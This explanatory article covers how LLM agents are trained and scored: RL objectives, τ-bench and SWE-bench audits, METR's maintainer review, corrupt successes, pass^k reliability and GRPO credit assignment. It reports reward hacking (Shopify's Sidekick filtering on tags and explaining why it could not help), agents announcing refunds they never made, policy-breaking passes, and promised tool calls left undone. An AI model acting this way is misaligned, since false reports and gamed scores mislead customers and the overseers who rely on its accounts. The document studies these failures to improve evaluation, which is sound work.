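# Objective functions for LLM agents: what task success misses and why rewards from verbal feedback favour style

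## What is an LLM agent trained to maximise?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter or an airline's booking system, reads the results, and uses them to choose its next step. Developers use scores to train agents and to compare finished ones. These scores are proxies for what people want from the agent. The two main kinds are a check on whether the task succeeded and a judgment, by a person or another language model, of how good the work looks. A success check can leave out how the agent reached the result and what it told the user. A judgment can be influenced by style, meaning features of wording and presentation, such as length, formatting and a confident tone, that can change while the work done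 stays the same.

### How a reward changes behaviour

The usual way to train against a score is reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a number for each (the reward), and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. When developers first applied it to chat assistants, each attempt was a single response to a single prompt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes what changes when the model becomes an agent. An agent acts many times in each attempt and observes only part of the state of the world, which can change between actions. The paper also divides an agent's actions into text, which a person or program reads and which leaves the outside world unchanged, and tool calls, which fetch information or alter something. An airline's customer would expect the message "your refund is on its way" to come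 with a refund, but the agent sends the message and issues the refund as separate actions, and it can do either without the other.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, tool calls and results. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) writes it as a sequence of observations, outputs and actions that ends with a single reward for completing the task. The model being trained is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action or token given everything so far. After the policy acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and training uses the reward to update the policy. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an LLM can also generate the new state and the reward.

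Formally, training looks for the model parameters θ that maximise the expected total reward:

J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and E is an average over the trajectories that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods for maximising this objective, the model makes several attempts at a task, with some randomness in its choices so that the attempts differ. For each attempt, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward, commonly an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that task. It then makes the choices in that attempt more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a larger shift for a larger difference. Over many attempts, rewarded behaviour becomes frequent. Later methods keep this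 principle. The group-relative update, for example, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that nearly all LLM training sets the discount factor γ to 1, and that many set-ups give a reward only at the end of an attempt. Every step is then credited with the same reward. Training on a passing attempt raises the probability of all its steps, including the pointless and forbidden ones. Comparing attempts can show which steps mattered, but only where the reward differs between attempts that included a step and attempts that left it out. What the developer wanted affects training only through the reward, R.

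### The goal, the objective and the metric

The intended goal, the training objective and the evaluation metric are easy to confuse. The intended goal is what should happen in the world: customers who are owed money get it, the agent follows the company's rules, and people hear the truth about what it did. The training objective is J(θ), which a computer can calculate. The evaluation metric is the number that a benchmark or company dashboard reports afterwards. A proxy objective is any score that developers optimise or report in place of the goal, so the training objective and the metric are both proxies, and they may differ.

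*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark in which an agent with a set of tools and a written policy serves a customer played by another language model. When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward by multiplying two terms, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. For example, in a task where the customer wants to know how much money two options would save, the program searches for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Yao and colleagues write that a reward of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for a successful episode, since the agent might return an item without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires.

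Even with the reward fixed, the choice of metric affects how agents compare. The simplest metric is the average reward over tasks. Yao and colleagues add pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds half the time on each of two tasks has the same average reward, 0.5, as one that always succeeds on one task and never on the other. On pass^2, the first agent scores 0.25 and the second 0.5. Training that maximises average reward does not favour either agent, but the difference matters to a company that needs the same request to work every day.

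### Where the reward comes from

Programmatic checks are the cheapest source of reward. A program runs the agent's code against unit tests (small scripts that each confirm one expected behaviour), compares a final answer with an answer key, or compares the end state of a database with the correct one. It then gives an outcome reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Polished phrasing does not raise this reward, which is a large part of its appeal. But the reward is only as good as the key. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's account of scoring a model that extracts facts from military press releases, reports that 197 of the 4,822 reference records spell an Afghan province "paktya" instead of the usual "paktia", so a naive comparison marks the usual spelling wrong on those records.

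Much work has no key at all. Nobody can write a unit test for a good apology, so developers turn to human judgment: people rate attempts or, more commonly, pick the better of two. Since a training run needs far more scores than people can supply, developers then fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict those preferences and scores new outputs by itself. It can also learn from preferences that another AI model supplies. The typical form, as Yang and colleagues describe, is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

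P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by two points, the probability that the rater prefers it is about 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts r until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Anything that influences the raters' choices can therefore affect the scores r gives, whether it is the correctness of a refund or the warmth of the message about it.

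A judge needs no fitting, because developers prompt a language model to grade the attempt or to rank several attempts at the same task. They often supply a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. A rubric for refunds might give 5 points for confirming eligibility first, 3 for stating the correct amount and 2 for courtesy. A polite and accurate agent that skipped the eligibility step would get 5 out of 10, if the judge could see that the step was missing. Without a rubric, the grade depends on what the judge model's own training has led it to favour.

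Developers also combine these sources. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* gives the example of a reward based 30 per cent on programmatic checks and 70 per cent on a judge's score. It also describes gates, which set the reward to zero when an output fails a required condition, regardless of its other scores. For example, an answer in a broken file format gets zero and does not need to be scored by a judge.

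Ratings and grades are based on verbal feedback, which is what a person or a model says in words about an attempt. An example is "you cancelled the right booking but never checked whether the fare was refundable". A developer can have this remark converted into a number, say 0.6, called a verbal-feedback reward, or keep it as text for the agent to read before a second try. An update like REINFORCE can use the number directly, but the number omits what went wrong and where.

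Each of these scores departs from the goal in some cases, and optimisation favours behaviour that scores well in those cases too. Reward hacking means raising the proxy objective in a way that does not serve the intended goal. Yang and colleagues recount the classic example of a boat-racing agent that was rewarded for collecting items. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* relays a report from the e-commerce company Shopify of similar behaviour in Sidekick, its LLM assistant for merchants. Asked to select customers with the status "enabled", the model learned to filter on customers' tags for that word instead of using the account-status field. On difficult tasks, it learned to explain why it could not help. Training raises the probability of whatever scored well, so a model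 can learn such shortcuts without any intention to cheat. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

### One refund, four runs

As an example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and refund 686 dollars. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the source of the amount. It opens with an airline agent that announces an updated reservation and a refund of 686 dollars, neither of which is in the database. The cancellation rules in this example are those that Yao and colleagues wrote for their airline. Customers may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they may cancel business tickets at any time, but economy tickets only if they have travel insurance that covers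 the reason. The cancellation tool, which the agent calls through an interface (API), does not enforce these rules. The written policy warns that "The API does not check these for the agent".

Suppose that this particular booking does qualify. The attempt can still go several ways:

| Run | What the agent did | What it told the customer | End-state check | Judge swayed by the closing message (illustrative numbers) |
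|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Proper refund | Confirmed eligibility, cancelled, refunded 686 dollars | The refund is made | 1 | 0.9 |
| (b) Unchecked refund | Cancelled and refunded 686 dollars without confirming eligibility | The refund is made | 1 | 0.9 |
| (c) Invented refund | Made no refund | The refund is made | 0 | 0.9 |
| (d) Honest failure | Made no refund | The refund did not go through | 0 | 0.4 |

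The end-state check scores both the proper refund and the unchecked refund 1. Looking up a booking to see whether it qualifies only reads the database, so both runs leave it in the same state. The check penalises skipping the lookup only when the booking does not qualify, since the refund then leaves the database in the wrong state and scores 0. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run like (b) a corrupt success, meaning that the end state is right but the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user on the way. Depending on the model, 27 to 78 per cent of the benchmark successes it examined were corrupt.

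At the bottom of the table, the check gives 0 to both the invented refund and the honest failure. Both scores are correct, since the customer got no money in either run. But after the invented refund the customer waits for a payment that will never come, while after the honest failure they know to phone the airline. Advani found the invented kind in a little under half of the failed airline and retail runs, calls it false success, and notes that the binary reward merges it with honest failure.

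The judge in the last column scores the honest failure below the other runs, even the one with the invented refund. It also gives the proper refund and the invented one the same score. If the judge reads only the request and the closing message, it can hardly tell them apart, because the agent can end all of the first three runs with the same sentence. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) confirmed this with a simulated support desk and faults that leave the reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. With random sampling switched off, a judge that saw only the request and reply returned the same verdict on the faulty run and the matching run without the fault in all 151 pairs. More information removes that limit but does not guarantee a better verdict. Advani's judges could read whole trajectories and still treated confident closing language as evidence that the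 work was complete.

Runs with tied scores are also treated alike in training. Let the baseline be the average score of the four runs. Under the end-state check the average is 0.5, so an update reinforces the proper and the unchecked refund equally (+0.5 each) and discourages the invented refund and the honest failure equally (−0.5 each). Under the judge the average is 0.775, so the proper, unchecked and invented refunds all get +0.125 and the honest failure gets −0.375. Training then discourages only the run in which the agent admitted that it had failed. Sidekick's habit of explaining why it could not help suggests that simply raising the reward for such admissions is not a safe remedy. Adding the two scores together would not fix the problem either. The sum would rank the invented refund above the honest failure, and it would still give the proper and the unchecked refund the same total,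 since neither score depends on the step that distinguishes them.

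## What can a pass/fail score hide?

In the refund example, a score of 1 meant that the final database matched the answer key. The agent could have earned that score without confirming that the booking qualified. A pass/fail score can also hide that the tests are wrong or cover only part of the job, or that an agent that passes today may fail the same request tomorrow. Researchers measured each of these problems on coding and customer-service benchmarks in 2026, though some of the measurements are much more reliable than others.

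### Passing patches that maintainers would refuse

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. Each task is based on an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The rest already pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch breaks nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

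In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether real projects would accept patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They chose to merge each patch or request changes, and gave a main reason whenever they requested changes.

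The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. Refusals are therefore a noisy signal, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted, for example, gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7), and maintainers would have refused roughly half of the passing patches. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so the average may not hold for the benchmark's other nine projects.

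METR also expressed the gap in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. These values are rough because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it.

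The meaning of the gap depends on why the maintainers refused the patches. A patch that passes without fixing the bug shows that the tests were incomplete, while one that fixes the bug in verbose code that ignores the project's conventions falls short of a standard the tests never measured. METR's form listed core functionality, breakage of other code and code quality as reasons for refusal. METR charts the split for each model but gives no totals, so we can't tell how many of the 24 points each reason accounts for. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul notes that maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code. He adds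 that a verdict on code quality partly reflects the maintainer's taste, which the acceptance rate for human patches supports.

Test scores and maintainers' decisions also did not always change together from one model to the next. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of attempts that passed the tests and that maintainers accepted rose sharply, but so did the share that passed with a fault in core functionality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the accepted share barely changed, but many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code, which appears as clear progress in the automated score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models. METR estimates that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but treats this as weak evidence. The difference shrinks to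 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at their release are included.

The agents had only one attempt, which is the most important caveat. They never saw the maintainers' objections, whereas a human contributor usually revises after a reviewer comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work, and it expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally have, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because projects normally require tests.

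The tasks were also small. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, against more than 500 in the work METR had studied in August 2025. In that earlier study, *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 tasks and counted a patch as complete only if they found no fault in its function, test coverage, documentation, formatting or general code quality. A larger change gives an agent more chances to miss something that no test covers, so the 24-point gap may understate the problem for bigger jobs. METR did not examine models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may overstate the problem for them.

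### Tests that fail correct work

METR assumed in its comparison that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and they found one task where valid work had failed the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, reported a much larger problem. It had audited 138 tasks, or 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks.

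In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have. One task is to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores its type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

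The figure of 59.4 per cent covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI examined. It chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so one would expect unfair tests to be more common among them. Even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the rate between 5 and 10 per cent, reasoning that project maintainers had merged every original fix and that three people had then reviewed each task. The reviewers evidently missed many faults.

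Because the audit chose tasks that models had failed, it turned up tests that are too strict and tended to miss tests that are too lenient. METR's maintainers mostly looked at passing patches, so they found lenient tests instead. Strict tests lower a reported score and lenient ones raise it, and the size of either effect cannot be worked out from the score alone. If strict tests are common, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches that METR counted as failures, and the true gap would be smaller than 24 points. Correcting for the one task in 27 barely changed METR's estimate, but METR had not picked those tasks at random.

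A pass can also come from memory. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs the parameter `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. With tests like these, a model that has memorized the original code can outscore an equally capable one that has not. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

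It withdrew that recommendation later in the year. By then the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which started from an automated filter rather than one model's failures. The filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts across the benchmark and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. Any faults that the filter missed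 in the other 445 tasks would add to these totals.

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little of the requested feature and so allow an incomplete patch to pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agent review for 4.1 per cent.

The audit also implies that a model scoring 80.3 per cent passed some broken tasks. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, only 72.6 per cent are sound. The broken tasks it passed make up at least 8 per cent of the benchmark on this count, and at least 14 per cent on the engineers' count. Some of these passes may be incomplete patches that met lenient tests. In others, the model must have matched a requirement that the description omitted or misstated, by inferring it from the surrounding code, getting lucky, remembering it or exploiting the test.

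### The right end state by the wrong route

Even a complete and correct test of the end state would have passed the unchecked refund. Cao and colleagues, who call such runs corrupt successes, score the whole trajectory on four axes. Utility is the benchmark's own pass or fail. Efficiency covers time, tokens, tool calls and redundant steps. Interaction quality covers how much the customer has to say and whether the agent follows the customer's stated preferences and answers their questions. The fourth axis, procedural integrity, consists of comparisons between things that ought to agree:

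- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions agree with the written policy.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what the agent tells the customer about the policy agrees with the policy.
- **Execution consistency:** the actions that the agent claims to have taken agree with its tool calls.
- **Data faithfulness:** the prices, dates and other details that the agent reports agree with what its tools returned.

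Advani counted false successes among failed runs, and these came from a failure of execution consistency. Here the same fault can occur in runs that passed.

These four comparisons, together with following the customer's intent (I_intent) and answering their questions (I_qf), serve as six gates. Each takes the value 0 or 1, and the gated score is the product of all of them with the original score U:

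U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

A single violation therefore reduces a successful run's score to zero. The unchecked refund has U = 1 and I_pc = 0, so U′ = 0. Cao and colleagues use U′ only to evaluate finished agents, though a developer could also train agents on it.

They applied it to three agents on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, running each task four times. The table gives the success rate and pass^4, the chance that all four runs succeed, before and after gating.

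| Agent and domain | Success | Success, gated | Successes flagged as corrupt | pass^4 | pass^4, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
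| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Gating reverses the order of two agents. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 has a higher plain success score than Kimi-K2-Thinking (0.68 against 0.61), but a lower score after gating (0.16 against 0.27). The agents also break different rules. In the airline runs, nearly half of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations were misstatements of the policy. Mistral-Large-3 often got refund sums wrong or invented flight details. GPT-5 most often took actions that the policy forbids. It also often promised an action after the customer had agreed to it, then didn't call the tool.

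The percentages depend on the judgment of GPT-5, which looked for violations by reading the policy, the correct answer and the full transcript of each run. For two types of error, Cao and colleagues compared the agent's actions with the benchmark's list of expected actions, which confirmed about 90 per cent of the judge's findings. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly sampled findings of other types. The researchers also read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with about 124 of them. Some false alarms were about wording, such as "forfeited" where the policy had "non-refundable". Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's airline figure from 27 to 25 per cent and Mistral-Large-3's from 78 to about 74, so they do not explain the result.

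However, reading the flagged successes could not reveal violations that the judge missed. If it missed many, the true shares are higher. GPT-5 also graded its own runs along with those of the other two agents. If it graded its own runs more leniently, part of its lead in the table is an artefact of the grading, though this would not affect the order of Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3.

The benchmark itself is another source of doubt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relays an earlier finding that 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous specification. The number of flagged runs implies that Cao and colleagues used all 50. Where the key is wrong, an agent might have to break the policy to pass. The judge would be right to flag that run, but the fault would lie in the task. Cao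 and colleagues also found runs that passed by accident because the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

The gates also treat all violations alike. A loosely worded rule and an unauthorised refund both reduce the score to zero, so a gated pass^4 of 0.24 does not mean that an agent does serious harm on the other 76 per cent of tasks. There is good evidence that many τ-bench successes involve a broken rule or a false statement to the customer, but weaker evidence for the exact share and little evidence of how much harm the violations would do.

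### Success that does not repeat

The drop from success rate to pass^4 in the table occurs even without the gates, because agents do not solve the same tasks every time. The counterpart of pass^k is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent succeeds at a given task with probability p, then for that task

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the benchmark reports the average over tasks. As k grows, pass^k falls or stays level and pass@k rises or stays level.

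Consider two agents with an average success rate of 60 per cent. One always solves the same 60 per cent of the tasks and never solves the rest. The other solves every task 60 per cent of the time. The airline runs of Cao and colleagues happen to include a real agent with the same average:

| Agent | Average success | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
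| Solves every task 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 on τ-bench airline tasks, ungated | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

GPT-5 falls between the two extremes. It solved 44 per cent of the tasks in all four runs and 26 per cent in none. On the remaining 30 per cent, the result varied between runs. An airline could send customers straight to a person for the tasks that GPT-5 never solves. The tasks with varying results are harder to handle, because a successful trial run doesn't guarantee that the next customer with the same request will get the same outcome.

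The right metric depends on whether anyone can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a good test suite can generate four patches and keep one that passes, so pass@4 describes what they would get. An airline cannot issue four refunds and then keep the correct one, so pass^k is closer to the customer's experience when an agent acts directly on their account. A high pass@k shows only that the agent can sometimes complete the task.

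The share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded is a better estimate of pass^2 than the square of the observed success rate. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs, both runs succeeded in 3 of the 10 possible pairs, which gives 0.30, while squaring the observed rate of 0.6 gives 0.36. Squaring overstates pass^2 on average, and the error matters most when there are few runs. With exactly four runs per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

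### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat repeated success as one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues take four dimensions of reliability from those fields and define twelve measures for agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
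| Consistency | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | Stability of cost, time and number of calls between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes such as reordered fields or new date formats |
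| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
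| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over runs that have one |

The formula for outcome consistency gives 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one that it solves half the time. The agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks therefore scores 1, while the agent that solves every task 60 per cent of the time has a true score of 0.04. With only five runs per task, the second agent's measured score would be about 0.23 on average, because a few runs can agree by chance, so small differences between low scores mean little.

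Calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the success rate, is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence after every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person choose which results to check. An agent that reports 95 per cent after its successes and 90 per cent after its failures is badly overconfident, yet a company could catch every failure by setting a threshold between the two figures. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

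Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from three developers, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. They ran each agent five times on each task, with random sampling switched off where possible. They also reworded each instruction in five ways and injected tool failures with a probability of 20 per cent. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

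Over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, accuracy rose steadily. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

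Newer models, especially the Claude models, give better-calibrated confidence ratings. Discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate a model's successes from its failures, also improved on τ-bench, but it started low. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by declining the tasks on which they were least confident. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that wants to send only doubtful cases to a person would gain little from these ratings.

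Reliability needs to be measured separately unless an agent is almost perfectly accurate. An agent that solves every task every time scores 1 for outcome consistency, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks. Below it, agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, as the two 60 per cent agents do. However, the evidence behind the trend is narrow. It comes from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and a single agent set-up on each. Switching off random sampling may also make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

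The *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 on HAL, a leaderboard run by Princeton researchers, lists consistency and robustness as well as accuracy. On one benchmark, the model scores 62.8 per cent for accuracy, 0.61 for consistency and 0.95 for robustness; on the other, it scores 79.5 per cent, 0.84 and 0.97. So this recent model, too, has more trouble repeating a result than coping with disturbances.

Its safety scores of 1.00 and 0.96 seem inconsistent with the 27 to 78 per cent of successes that Cao and colleagues flagged. Part of the difference is that newer models break fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly lower violation rates in the latest models, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common fault. The two studies also count different things. For the safety score on τ-bench, GPT-4o judges violations such as unauthorised changes, wrong amounts and skipped identity checks,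 but there is no separate test for telling a customer something false about the policy. The score also weights the frequency of violations by their average severity, from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to 1 for a high-severity one. An agent could therefore score 0.96 by committing a low-severity violation in 16 per cent of its runs or a high-severity one in 4 per cent.

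## How much can an agent learn from one success signal per attempt?

Even a perfect test of the end state gives only one score for a whole attempt. If an agent takes forty actions to change a flight and scores 0, the score does not show where it went wrong. Working out how much each action contributed to the result is called credit assignment. It gets harder as tasks get longer, because more actions share one score and fewer attempts succeed.

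### How GRPO spreads one reward over an attempt

Most of the experiments below build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or use it for comparison. The policy attempts the same task G times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, apply the formula to whole trajectories, so that attempt i gets the advantage

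Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token that the model wrote during attempt i receives this same advantage. As in REINFORCE, its sign determines whether the tokens become more or less probable, but GRPO limits how far one update can go.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Other results give other values:

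| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer result gets the larger advantage, so a single success on a hard task has a strong effect. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences between scores. In the refund example, the judge gave three runs 0.9 and the honest failure 0.4, which become advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. The advantages would be the same if the honest failure had scored 0.89. A judge's slight but consistent preference can therefore affect training as much as a strong one.

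When all attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. An agent that solves a task 2 per cent of the time fails all 8 attempts in a group with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85 per cent. Those groups contain no information about how to do the task. Even with 64 attempts per group, about 27 per cent of groups contain no success. Likewise, an agent that solves a task 98 per cent of the time succeeds on every attempt in about 85 per cent of groups of 8. At a success rate of 50 per cent, all 8 attempts get the same reward in fewer than 1 per cent of groups.

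A group of attempts that all earn the same reward can still change the model, because the training objective usually includes terms unrelated to the task, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model and a bonus for varied output. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the rewards varied between attempts and measured how much each term contributed to the update. The task term contributed more when rewards varied more, while the other terms' contribution stayed constant. On tasks where rewards barely differed, the unrelated terms dominated the update.

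They connect this to what they call template collapse, where the model's reasoning varies in wording but hardly depends on the problem. Entropy, the usual measure of variety in a model's output, does not detect it. To detect it, they calculated which prompt in a batch was most likely to have produced a given piece of reasoning. If the reasoning has collapsed into a template, this guess is no better than chance, or 1 in 64 for a batch of 64 prompts. A related measure had a modest correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while entropy's correlation had the wrong sign, at −0.11 to −0.14. Their remedy is to update the model only on the tasks with the most varied rewards.

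Groups with mixed results have a different problem, which is that the same action can receive positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. The model succeeded on 76.7 per cent of tasks needing at most four steps, but only 53.5 per cent of those needing more than seven. At the worst point in training, over 40 per cent of the actions that recurred in identical states received conflicting credit. For example, picking up the right pan gets positive credit if the agent later heats it and negative credit if the agent later gets lost.

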